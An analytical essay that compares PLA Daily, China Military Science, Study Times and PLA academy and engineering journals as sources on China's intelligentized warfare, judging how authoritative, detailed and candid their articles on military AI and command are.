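# PLA Daily and other Chinese military journals on intelligentized warfare: authority, depth and candor

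## The publications, their owners and their readers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems are decisive. Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is the wider process of applying AI across the armed forces, including logistics and training. The PLA treats it as the third stage of its modernization, after mechanization and informatization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organization RAND, explains how the stages build on each other. Mechanization gives the PLA weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization adds digital technology that collects data from those weapons and connects them. Once a large modern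 force produces vast amounts of data, it needs AI to manage the data and automate some of the weapons, so that commanders can decide faster and the services can coordinate more easily.

In October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization. Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs its Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Yatsuzuka (2019) points out in *China’s 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* that the government's 2019 defense white paper put intelligent warfare "on the horizon"; the 2015 edition had described only a shift toward informatized war. Neither Xi's call nor the white paper came with a published concept of how the PLA would fight such a war. CNA, an American defense research center, surveyed 52 Chinese articles for *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) and found no official understanding of the term. *China’s Military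 AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also found no official guidance on the PLA's concepts for intelligentized warfare, and judged that the definitions in circulation are deliberately vague.

There is, however, a very large secondary literature. CSET estimates that Chinese military strategists and defense academics have produced thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles, and foreign analysts work mainly from these. The publications differ in whose views their articles represent, how much they explain and how openly they discuss risks. Much of that difference comes from who owns each publication and who its intended readers are.

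### PLA Daily

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. It first appeared on 1 January 1956 and comes out seven days a week. *People's Liberation Army Daily*, a profile in the State Media Monitor database, lists it as part of the PLA News Communication Center, which the PLA formed in February 2018 by merging the newspaper's publishing house with the military's other main news media. The center belongs to the Commission's Political Work Department, which handles Party, ideological and personnel work in the armed forces. Its staff are serving soldiers and military civilians, who are promoted through the military's own system. No outside board or regulator can overrule the military's political authorities on what the paper prints.

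Each of the PLA's seven former military regions, which were territorial commands, ran its own newspaper, one of them dating from 1930. *China-PLA Reforms* (2016), a note from the Indian research center CCAS, records that these papers closed in January 2016, leaving PLA Daily and its affiliate, China National Defense News, as the military's only dailies. The two share a newsroom organization, so an argument that appears in both is not independently corroborated.

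PLA Daily's readers are mostly active-duty members of the PLA and of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. According to State Media Monitor, the military requires subscriptions down to the level of the squad, the army's smallest unit, so many of these readers did not choose the paper. Anyone else in China can buy a copy for 0.80 yuan or subscribe for 20.80 yuan a month.

Very little of PLA Daily concerns AI. In 2025 it ran more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theory articles, or about seven a day, on Xi's thought and the whole of the Party's political and military agenda, according to State Media Monitor, which took the figure from the paper's annual social responsibility report. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025 the paper ran one or two articles a month on how AI can strengthen "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target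 to striking it. Kill chains are only one topic within intelligentized warfare, so the total number of AI articles must be higher. But even several times as many would make up only a few percent of the paper's opinion and theory writing.

PLA Daily regularly runs articles on intelligentized warfare in a column on its Military Forum page (军事论坛) called "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观), which had passed 70 installments by April 2023. A later installment, Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), is about artificial general intelligence, or AI on a par with human intelligence. It filled page 7 of the 21 January 2025 issue, beneath a standing banner with Xi's instruction to study military affairs, war and fighting, and ran with an editor's introduction and a short afterword by Ye Chaoyang. Rong and Hu both work at the College of Joint Operations of the PLA's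 National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

Other contributors are much more junior, or at least much further from the theory establishment. The kill-chain articles that Wang and colleagues collected came from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, a heavy combined-arms brigade and the Henan Provincial Military District, as well as from the National Defense University, the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute for military theory. An article in the paper may therefore come from a wargame designer or an officer in a field unit, and the byline is often the only quick way to tell. These signed theory articles, which cover military thought and carry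 their authors' names, differ from unsigned editorials, which give the newspaper's own position.

PLA Daily is the easiest of the publications for a foreign reader to obtain. It has been on public sale since 1987, and its articles appear free on China Military Online, the PLA's news site. The state news agency Xinhua, the newspaper Guangming Daily and the commercial portal Sina also reposted the article by Rong and Hu. Older issues are available in East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*, which covers the paper's seven decades.

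The reposts can mislead anyone who counts them as separate evidence. The Ministry of National Defense's website, for example, looks like a second official outlet. It opened on trial in August 2009 and formally in August 2011. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC’s MND Websites* (2025) traces it to China Military Online, then an affiliate of PLA Daily. Both sites are now part of the same News Communication Center as the newspaper.

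Free access also has gaps. A PDF of the complete issue of 21 January 2025 was once online but has since disappeared, according to the English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, who posted an annotated version on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The text is still online, but without the page layout, which analysts need to judge how prominently the editors placed an article. Language is probably the bigger obstacle. The same translator found only one earlier English version, which was partial, contained errors and came out a year after the original.

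### China Military Science

China Military Science (中国军事科学) is the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which runs it with the China Society of Military Science, according to *China Military Science*, a catalog entry by Oriprobe, a commercial vendor of Chinese periodicals. The entry describes the contents as long, high-level military papers.

Its readers are PLA officers. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army, likens it to *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*, the American journals in which officers and scholars argue about strategy. The issue numbers Thomas cites go up to six a year, which suggests that it comes out every two months. Its articles can be much longer than a newspaper column. One from 2001, on the meaning of the word "strategy", is eight pages long.

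Thomas went through more than 400 article titles from the journal. Among them were 21 from 1999 to 2003 on "high-tech local war", the kind of war the PLA was then preparing for, and 32 from 2013 to 2018 on civil-military integration. Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao Zedong appear throughout. AI is one of many subjects in the journal, as it is in PLA Daily, and intelligentized warfare is the latest in a series of official descriptions of future war to appear there.

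Foreign readers have long been able to get the journal, though less easily than the newspaper. Thomas had issues only from 1999 onward. Each issue has a table of contents in English, so a reader without Chinese can see which topics become more or less common but cannot follow the arguments. The catalog entry lists academic exchange inside and outside the military, at home and abroad, among the journal's purposes, so its editors presumably expect foreign specialists to read it.

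### Study Times and National Defense Reference

Study Times (学习时报) belongs to the Central Party School, which trains Party officials and is outside the armed forces. *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional culture is a unique strategic resource") shows the paper's masthead above an extract from Hsiung (2016). According to the masthead, the paper dates from September 1999, is read mainly by intellectuals and by Party and government officials at all levels, and is openly distributed in China and abroad. The masthead gives Monday as the day of publication, but the extract ran on a Thursday, so by 2016 the paper was probably coming out more than once a week.

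War is a side subject in Study Times. CSIS's *Original Source*, a page from a translation project at the Washington think tank, describes the paper as a place for authoritative analysis of Party directives and of theoretical and practical questions for officials. One piece on the page is about modernizing the financial system. An officer who writes for Study Times is addressing civilian officials, many of whom will know little about command systems or sensors. Readers without Chinese can read a small selection of the paper in the project's English translations.

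It is unclear who publishes National Defense Reference (国防参考) or whether it still appears. It may come from the PLA Daily publishing house. State Media Monitor does not name it among the newspaper's sister titles, which include PLA Pictorial, Military Correspondent and World Military, but that list is incomplete, so the omission does not rule this out. Until its ownership is known, an analyst should not use it as an independent check on PLA Daily. It is also easy to confuse with National Defense (国防), a journal that Thomas cites.

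### The academy journals

PLA universities and academies run their own periodicals, and their staff also publish in specialist journals elsewhere. Wang and colleagues drew on 16 periodicals with PLA ties and found more than 100 relevant articles in nineteen months. Such journals fall into two kinds that have little in common except that their authors are in the military.

Theory journals deal with strategy, command and ethics. China Military Science is the most prominent, and its owner's rank sets it apart from the rest. National Defense Science & Technology (国防科技), another theory journal, is closer to technology and follows foreign weapons and defense research for military scientists and teachers. The one catalog entry that describes it, Oriprobe's *National Defense Science & Technology*, is inconsistent about who owns it. The entry's description ties the journal to the National University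 of Defense Technology, but its organizer line names the Academy of Military Sciences and an office for defense mobilization. The description is more plausible, but an analyst who wants to attribute an article to one institution should check the journal itself.

Engineering journals publish work on algorithms, sensors and control for other engineers. Morris and Gao describe two papers from August 2025 in *PLA Watch*, a monthly newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Electronics Optics & Control (电光与控制) carried a paper from the Naval Aviation University and a numbered PLA unit on how software agents can make decisions in air combat when they have only partial information. Radio Engineering (无线电工程) carried one from the Air Force Engineering University and two more numbered units on locating early-warning aircraft with drones and passive radar, which receives signals without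 transmitting. The newsletter gives the authors' affiliations but not the journals' owners, so the papers are better evidence of what PLA engineers work on than of what any academy has chosen to publish.

Access is hardest for this last group. Morris and Gao present each paper as an abstract with a link to CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main database of Chinese academic journals. The full text generally requires a subscription, and since 2023 CNKI has closed some of its collections, such as dissertations and conference papers, to subscribers abroad. According to the abstracts, the new training method in the air combat paper is faster and the positioning error in the passive radar paper falls significantly, but neither abstract gives any figures. The test conditions and any reported failures are in the full text.

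The PLA also publishes periodicals that it distributes only within its own ranks. Foreign analysts can seldom consult them, so they do not know how much of the debate on intelligentized warfare takes place there or whether it is blunter than the public debate. Nearly everything they quote comes from texts that the PLA or the Party was willing to let outsiders see.

| Publication | Owner | Frequency | Main readers | What a foreign reader can get |
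|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily | Central Military Commission | Daily | Soldiers and officers of all ranks | Articles free online; commercial archive from 1956 |
| China Military Science | Academy of Military Sciences, with the China Society of Military Science | Apparently six issues a year | PLA officers | Issues from 1999; contents list in English |
| Study Times | Central Party School | Probably more than weekly | Party and government officials, intellectuals | Openly distributed; some English translations |
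| National Defense Reference | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Theory journals | PLA academies and universities | Varies | Officers, military teachers and researchers | Varies by journal; some titles internal to the PLA |
| Engineering journals | Varies; authors from PLA academies and units | Varies | Engineers | Abstracts; full text usually by CNKI subscription |

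## Authority: whom an article speaks for

A text's authority is how far a reader can take it as the position of the institution that published it. Foreign analysts often call Chinese military texts "authoritative", but they use the word in at least four senses. Sometimes they mean only that the institution permitted the text, because an editor or political officer found nothing unacceptable in it. Sometimes they mean that the institution endorses the text's view. Sometimes they mean that the author's rank or post makes the view likely to influence policy. In the strictest sense, an authoritative text is binding doctrine, which tells officers how to plan and fight.

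An article can have one kind of authority without the others. In a 2020 report for Brookings, Elsa Kania calls the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology "authoritative institutions". Their staff train commanders and advise on policy, so their views probably have influence, but the PLA has not necessarily adopted what any one of them writes.

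Doctrine is the easiest of the four to rule out. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, describes three levels of official military thought: first the Party leader's military theory, then military strategy, and then the operational concepts that the PLA's research institutes develop. In the most recent official documents on strategy, the expected form of war is still "informationised local war", and intelligentized warfare has not yet become an established formula. The PLA confirmed in November 2020 that a new outline for joint operations had taken effect, but it did not publish the outline. A newspaper or journal article on intelligentized warfare is therefore not doctrine, and a foreign reader has no published doctrine to compare it with. It remains uncertain whether the institution endorsed the article or merely allowed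 its publication, and how much its author matters.

### How analysts grade Chinese texts

Peter Mattis, an American specialist on the PLA, credits CNA with the best guidelines for grading PLA sources. Mattis (2015) writes in *Observations on PLA Studies* that, under these guidelines, an authoritative book usually has principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and its editors have coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments. Coordination matters because it gives those departments a chance to object.

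In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Mattis contrasts two books that foreign writers like to quote. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences produced *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with PLA departments. *Unrestricted Warfare* presents the personal views of two colonels. Mattis thinks an analyst who prefers the colonels' book is a poor guide to how the PLA plans to fight.

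Almost every article on intelligentized warfare would fail this test, since they have named authors and no editorial committee. Mattis accepts this consequence, writing that apart from factual news, most opinions in PLA publications about tactics and procedures are "just opinions". He says the PLA prints them because a military that wants to run fast, closely coordinated operations needs its officers to discuss equipment and tactics with each other, and he thinks they can do so only in open publications.

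A second scheme, in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), ranks the statements that China's leaders, ministries and main Party newspaper, People's Daily, make during international crises. People's Daily speaks for the Party's Central Committee only in certain formats. The most authoritative is the very rare "editorial department article", followed by the editorial (社论) and the commentator article (评论员文章). Pieces by an "observer" or a "special commentator" are quasi-authoritative. Signed articles and ordinary news reports do not speak for the leadership.

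PLA Daily also publishes editorials and commentator articles. According to Godwin and Miller, these represent the newspaper as an institution, but their authority is a step or more below that of People's Daily. A signed theory article gives only its authors' position, which the newspaper agreed to print. Nearly all the articles that foreign analysts quote on intelligentized warfare are signed.

Godwin and Miller, however, designed their ranking to detect threats of force, and it works best for that. In the border crisis with Vietnam, People's Daily published its first authoritative comment on 4 September 1978 and its first editorial on 10 November. In another editorial on 25 December, it declared that Hanoi had "gone far enough", and China attacked on 17 February 1979. Analysts could follow the escalation because the articles rose in rank as their wording became stronger. Articles on how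 soldiers might one day work with machines do not form such a sequence. Their low rank shows that Beijing is not using them to warn a foreign government, but readers can infer little from it about whether senior officers agree with them.

### The case for PLA Daily

Many readers nevertheless treat signed articles in PLA Daily as the military's own view. Their argument has three steps:

1. PLA Daily is the organ of the Central Military Commission.
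2. Nothing appears in it without authorization.
3. Its articles therefore state the PLA's position.

Nobody disputes the first step. The second is also sound, as long as "authorization" is not taken to mean that the Commission's members read every article before it appears, which they can hardly do for a daily newspaper. In most cases, it probably means that editors and political officers, who know what the Commission will accept, approved the text.

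Publication does not show that an article states official policy, because an editor can authorize it simply as an acceptable contribution to a debate. CNA warns that the ideas in the 52 articles it surveyed "may not represent official policy", although 69 percent of the articles came from PLA Daily. The writers also disagreed about autonomous systems. Most expected humans to remain in command of them, at least at the strategic level, while a minority expected machines to replace humans completely in time. Some of this disagreement probably appeared in PLA Daily, given its share of the sample, and the two positions cannot both be PLA policy.

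Derek Solen writes in *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* (China Brief, 2023) that PLA Daily's main purpose is to indoctrinate the troops and that its editors would never print "wrong" ideas. He concludes that articles on its Military Forum page are orthodox, though not definitively doctrine. This seems right, but several incompatible ideas can all be orthodox when the leadership has not chosen between them. Editors also take little risk in approving a vague article, because it commits the PLA to nothing specific. Researchers at NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, found that PLA Daily's articles on the war in Ukraine were often too vague to yield explicit lessons.

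A better argument relies on repetition. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, assembled more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Their usual reason is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

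Lim concedes that these articles cannot reveal what officers privately believe, but argues that they show a position the institution has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise, even as it grew more enthusiastic about AI. He calls this evidence of institutional commitment rather than sincerity. This distinction answers much of the objection to the third step. A single article may be one officer's opinion, but it is hard to see why editors would print the same opinion for eight years if the leadership disliked it.

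The counts are better evidence of a steady commitment to reserving the final decision for humans than of a growing one. Articles expressing that commitment rose 3.4-fold, but articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share grew only from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share within that group hardly changed. Nobody coded the articles by hand, and one of the phrases counted was "human-in-the-loop", which an author might use to describe American practice. Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the paper frames the issue in a certain way.

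Repetition can also come from a campaign by one institution. From September to November 2019, the Academy of Military Sciences published a weekly series in PLA Daily on military big data. The series, which CNA lists among its sources, is good evidence that the Academy wanted officers to absorb its view of data. An analyst who counted the installments as independent opinions would overestimate how many people in the PLA shared that view.

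### Commanders in the newspaper and in procurement records

Procurement records seem to suggest the opposite. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. They went further in *China's AI Arsenal* (CSET, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in March. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they argued that China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command and that the PLA may be tempted to substitute AI for inexperienced officers.

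Lim found almost no support for such substitution in PLA Daily. CNA's earlier survey similarly found no article arguing that AI should make up for the "five incapables". This PLA slogan describes commanders who, as Wirth explains, cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, decide in time, deploy suitable troops or deal with the unexpected. Official media and professional journals had discussed these failings repeatedly, so weak commanders were a permitted subject. However, the two findings are not fully independent, because both rest largely on PLA Daily.

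The records and the newspaper conflict less than they first appear to. One of the requests sought a system to help operational-level commanders plan responses to major events. An officer who uses it still makes the decision, as the articles in PLA Daily require. But a commander who lacks experience may accept whatever plan the software ranks first, keeping formal authority while doing little of the judging himself. Another request sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, too many for any commander to examine each one's movements. PLA Daily's position on who bears responsibility is therefore weak evidence of how much officers will rely on AI in practice.

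Procurement records have a different kind of authority from theory articles. They show that some part of the PLA wanted a system enough to ask companies for bids, but they do not set out the PLA's view of command. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and did not count requests by military task. Their reading is hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the researchers omit citations to individual documents, which they consider sensitive. Neither they nor Lim can show what the PLA uses. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that nobody can accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

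Lim uses the contrast to argue that Xi may be imposing AI on a military whose professionals reject it as a replacement for commanders. But Xi chairs the Commission that owns the newspaper. After the defense ministry announced investigations of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, in January 2026, only Xi and one other member remained of the Commission's usual seven. If publication shows institutional commitment, that commitment is at least partly Xi's. He may see no conflict between praising commanders and buying software to assist them. Lim's data are good evidence of the public line, but they cannot show that the officer corps holds it in opposition to Xi.

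### Three hard cases

**Chen Dongheng** has written about military intelligentization in both the Party School's Study Times and the military's PLA Daily. CNA cites his Study Times articles from December 2017 and March 2020, and a May 2019 PLA Daily article he wrote with Dong Junlin. It cites the two later articles for much the same point, that algorithms are important in intelligentized warfare.

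Editors at two institutions were willing to print Chen's argument, which shows that it was acceptable to civilian Party officials as well as to the military. But the double publication adds little evidence that either the Party School or the Central Military Commission had endorsed it. Study Times supplied only about five of CNA's 52 articles, apparently including both of Chen's, so an analyst who took that small group as the Party School's view of future war would be relying heavily on Chen.

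Chai Shan's article on the future of air warfare appeared in September in PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's mouthpiece, according to the Washington Times (2026), which calls the newspaper Liberation Army News. Anyone who bought the newspaper could read the article, but the Washington Times misleadingly introduced it as "an internal Chinese military report". The same story reports that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank that translated the article, credited it with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

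In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, written for the Washington think tank CSBA, Ben Noon and Chris Bassler call comparable writings by Chinese theorists "not authoritative" but a useful glimpse of PLA thinking. Their description and the institute's can both be correct. The institute's phrase means that Chai's ideas are acceptable to the Commission. Noon and Bassler stress that the PLA has adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it, so the theorists' writings cannot be official policy.

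Chai's standing is harder to judge, because China Brief describes Chai as a frequent contributor to the Military Forum page whose affiliation is unclear. In May 2022, Chai argued there that absolute control of the air was unnecessary and hard to achieve, and that control over key areas at important stages was more practical. An April 2023 article came to a similar conclusion, and all its authors were from the Air Force Command College, the air force's highest school. Solen suggests that naming the college may mean the article represents the college's views, and perhaps those of the air force. This agreement gives Chai's argument more authority than publication on the Military Forum page does. Chai's later article on AI and air warfare needs similar support before readers can treat it as the air force's view.

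**A general writing in China Military Science** has more obvious credentials. Kania counts the journal among the authoritative ones, and the Academy of Military Sciences, which owns it, does much of the work on the PLA's operational concepts. A general's article there might be an early version of future doctrine or a proposal that the Academy later drops, and foreign readers may never find out which. Under the CNA guidelines, the article still counts as the work of a named individual.

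Even an article signed by the journal's editorial department may not state the journal's position. In April 2016 the department published a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo, the computer program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and on what AI would mean for command decisions. The byline shows that the editors thought the subject important, but the summary reports what the participants said and does not commit the journal to their answers.

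A general's post matters more than rank. Mattis complains that English-language reports quote retired officers and officers in academic posts more often than senior commanders and the people who develop new ways of operating. A general who teaches at a university may influence students for years without any say over current plans. Generals can also lose their influence suddenly. According to Wirth, the authorities disciplined and expelled more than 80 serving generals between 2012 and 2014 alone. An analyst who cites a general should therefore check which post the general held when the article appeared, and whether the general has since been purged.

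## Depth: how much an article explains, and to whom

A text's depth is how fully it explains mechanisms, evidence and technical limits. Depth is separate from authority. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) notes that China's 2019 defense white paper mentioned AI only briefly, although it was an official statement of government policy. An engineering paper can explain an algorithm step by step but commits only its authors. An analyst who wants to know how a Chinese targeting system might work will often learn more from a junior engineer's paper than from a general's article.

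How deep an article goes depends largely on its readers. PLA Daily has to make sense to squad leaders as well as staff officers, so many of its articles on AI mainly teach vocabulary. Of the 52 articles in CNA's survey, most of them from PLA Daily, 31 discussed data, algorithms or computing power, which the writers treat as the foundations of intelligentized warfare. Most of the 52 did not define intelligentized warfare itself. Lim describes similar stock phrases for autonomy in PLA Daily, where humans are "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop" depending on how much they delegate to the machine. Knowing these phrases is enough for an officer to follow a briefing, but an engineer who has to build the system also needs details such as how many seconds a human "on the loop" has to intervene, which are more likely to appear in a specialist journal.

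### How commanders and AI should share decisions

The differences are easiest to see on a single subject that all the publications cover, such as how commanders and AI should divide decision-making.

PLA Daily ran at least three articles on intelligentized warfare in about a month in late 2026. On 24 November its Military Forum page carried *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in modes of cognition in intelligentized warfare"), by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng. The article starts from the limits of the human brain. In earlier wars, reports traveled up the chain of command to a commander who judged them from experience, and whose judgment got worse once there was more information than one person could absorb. Zhang and Meng argue that AI should now do the sorting and calculating, and that the commander should concentrate on strategic judgment, weighing values and creative thinking.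 They call this "human brain qualitative, machine quantitative". In their account, the software rates incoming reports for reliability and timeliness, removes the noise and keeps an updated picture of the battlefield. It also searches a database of past wars and exercises, so that commanders can draw on more than their own experience.

Their most specific advice is about choosing a plan. Commanders used to look for the best one, but in a fast war the best plan keeps changing. Zhang and Meng therefore want software to list the possible plans quickly and estimate each one's chance of success and likely losses, so the commander can pick the most adaptable. They call this seeking a satisfactory solution instead of an optimal one.

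In an invented example of such a choice, plan A has a 70 percent chance of success if the enemy stays put and 30 percent if the enemy moves, while plan B has 60 and 55 percent. Plan B is more adaptable, and it is also more likely to succeed unless the probability that the enemy stays put is above about 71 percent. The choice therefore depends on how accurately that probability can be estimated. Zhang and Meng write that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, can estimate what the enemy will do. They do not say how accurate such estimates are or how a commander could recognize a bad one.

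The article gives almost no evidence. It names no system, exercise, test or battle, and its most concrete example is software that works out an opponent's habits of command from large volumes of communications data. It also omits the hardest part of its subject. Zhang and Meng write that the machine's advice may completely contradict the commander's intuition, and they welcome this as a source of new ideas, but they do not say which should prevail or on what grounds. They also want individual soldiers and drones to assess threats for themselves, so that a force can keep working after it loses a command post, but they do not say how much these soldiers and drones may then decide. These gaps are partly due to length, since the article has fewer than 3,000 Chinese characters.

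The other two articles fill some of the gaps. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms"), which People's Daily's website reposted on 3 December, divides the work in much the same way but adds that humans bear final responsibility. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), reposted on 5 November, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty at every stage of command rather than removed it. Zhang and Meng do not discuss this problem, which affects anyone who plans to rely on the software's probabilities. An analyst will therefore get a fuller account of a subject from several PLA Daily articles than from any one of them.

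Study Times treats the subject more generally. CNA cites Chen Dongheng's December 2017 Study Times article among those that envision humans and machines making decisions together, with humans dominant. It also cites the article on AI as a chance to offset the US military's technological superiority. China Policy's later *military AI key to future wars* is a short English summary of a Study Times piece that quotes Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology. Shi describes AI as a cluster of technologies that will upgrade the entire military chain, and the piece urges China to seize the opportunity. The summary cites no system or trial as evidence and does not specify which decisions a commander should keep.

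This probably suits the readers, since a Party official may have to decide whether military AI deserves money and talent but will never have to approve a strike plan. Liu's *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat* describes a Study Times series in which PLA experts set out priority technologies and expanded on Xi's call to innovate boldly. Officials can learn from such articles what the military wants and how that fits Xi's instructions.

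Two articles in China Military Science, which Bloomberg reported on in August 2026, have authors with more technical backgrounds. According to a Ukrainian retelling of Bloomberg's report on the site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants the PLA to collect and analyze huge amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce optimal plans, and AI should automate real-time decision-making. Zhu expects cognitive warfare, the contest over what each side perceives and decides, to be the basis of advanced combat power. In the other article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology propose strengthening joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms that help commanders process information and develop plans.

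Zhu seems to go further than these scholars by describing automation rather than assistance. Zhu also wants the optimal plans that Zhang and Meng told PLA Daily's readers not to chase. But these differences may be smaller than they look, because the wording was translated from Chinese into English and then Ukrainian. The retelling also gives the articles' conclusions without their evidence and leaves out which decisions Zhu would automate and at what level of command. In this form, two articles from China's leading military journal look about as thin as a newspaper column, though only the journal's own text can show whether they are.

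Engineering journals treat the same subject as a technical problem. In *作战方案智能推荐方法综述* ("A review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational plans"), Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026), all at the National University of Defense Technology, survey ways for software to recommend a plan to a command post. The review, published in Systems Engineering and Electronics, runs to more than 32,000 characters, over ten times the length of Zhang and Meng's article. It compares traditional methods with three kinds of AI. Broadly, search-based methods generate many candidate plans and look for the highest-scoring one, reasoning-based methods apply rules or past cases, and learning-based methods train on data or simulated battles. The review gives the advantages and disadvantages of each and the situations it suits.

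A review cites other people's research, so a reader can trace each claim to a study and check it. The word "recommendation" in the abstract implies that a commander makes the decision, but the abstract does not cover when the commander should reject the software's plan or who answers for the result. A second paper in the same issue, *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* ("Designing large language model applications for a command-and-control data platform"), starts from a specific problem, that existing data platforms do too little to speed up decisions, and proposes a layered design with a language model built for command and control. Other engineers study how commanders use such software. Wang and colleagues cite research on how it should adapt the options it presents to suit the user, the stage of the decision and the level of uncertainty. This comes much closer than PLA Daily to explaining how a commander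 and a machine would work together.

### What China Military Science adds

Bloomberg's two articles are a small sample of a journal that has discussed future war for decades. Thomas's study of twenty years of China Military Science gives a better idea of what the journal offers. The first issue of 1999 gave officers at least five articles on high-tech local war, including ones on early warning, problems of preparation and the value of a prompt decision.

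Readers of the journal could also follow an argument over several years. In 2002 the strategist Li Bingyan wrote that the PLA's tradition of stratagems had failed to incorporate technology, and that China should borrow boldly from Western military science. A year later another article in the journal supported Li, arguing that the PLA should stop relying on superior numbers and win by combining stratagems with technical means. Thomas sees the same idea in the work of leading Chinese theorists today. Readers can learn from the journal where a concept came from and what its author wanted to change. Newspaper columns on "human-machine fusion" seldom explain this.

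Thomas counted 21 titles on high-tech local war but only one on People's War, Mao's doctrine of mobilizing the population. The articles whose contents Thomas describes are about strategy and concepts. They explain why the PLA might want a technology, but readers need the engineering journals to learn how well it performs.

### Detailed articles in PLA Daily

PLA Daily does sometimes explain a subject in depth. The best example is the Academy of Military Sciences' 2019 series on military data, which had at least seven installments, each on a narrow topic. The first was about management data that the PLA already held but did not use, the sixth about pooling and circulating data, and the seventh about data that officers could not trust. According to CNA, the series recommended central databases, common formats and open standards. In the seventh installment, Lei Shuai and Lu Bin called for methods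 to test whether data were timely, authentic and credible. An officer in charge of a database could act on these recommendations.

A January 2025 article by Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, describes a process in even more detail. It compares precision strikes to a dispatch service that assigns orders as they come in. The system issues a live list of targets, and software compares the available weapons and the damage each is likely to do, assigns the strikes and coordinates the fire. Commanders no longer decide in advance which weapon will hit which target. In the passage, which Wang and colleagues quote, the software assigns the strikes "autonomously", with no step at which a commander approves them. That is surprising in a newspaper that so often reserves the final decision for humans, and a reader would notice it only because the article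 describes the process step by step.

So an article's depth depends on its format and authors as well as on the publication it appears in. Specialists writing a series can explain much more than two officers with half a page. But the data series and the dispatch article both describe what the PLA should build, and neither CNA nor Wang and colleagues report any test results from them. PLA Daily can be detailed about procedures and organization, but it is a poor source of measurements.

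### How studies chose their texts

Foreign studies of intelligentized warfare have drawn on very different mixtures of these publications.

| Study | Period | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | October 2017 to December 2020 | 52 articles: 69 percent from PLA Daily, 9 percent from Study Times, the rest from four other newspapers |
| CSET | 2016 to 2020 | 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defense industry engineers and academics |
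| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 items from 16 journals and from news media, including PLA Daily and state television |
| Puranen and Kukkola | January 2014 to October 2024 | Books, articles from CNKI and academic websites, and shorter commentary, especially from PLA Daily |

CNA searched for the Chinese terms for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published from the day in 2017 when Xi called for faster intelligentization, and coded the results by theme. This method suits questions about opinion. For instance, CNA found that 34 of the 52 articles discussed humans and machines working together. But CNA warns that its sources are not research publications, so they often give technical questions "short shrift" and may not reflect the technology that the PLA is developing. Over a quarter of the articles had authors from the Academy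 of Military Sciences, but their expertise evidently did not make up for the limits of the format.

CSET chose journals for nearly the opposite reason. It considered high-level plans a poor guide to AI development in practice and wanted to read the people who work on the technology day to day. Puranen and Kukkola mixed long and short texts to find assumptions that Chinese writers share. That is reasonable for their purpose, but many authors can repeat a shared assumption without explaining it.

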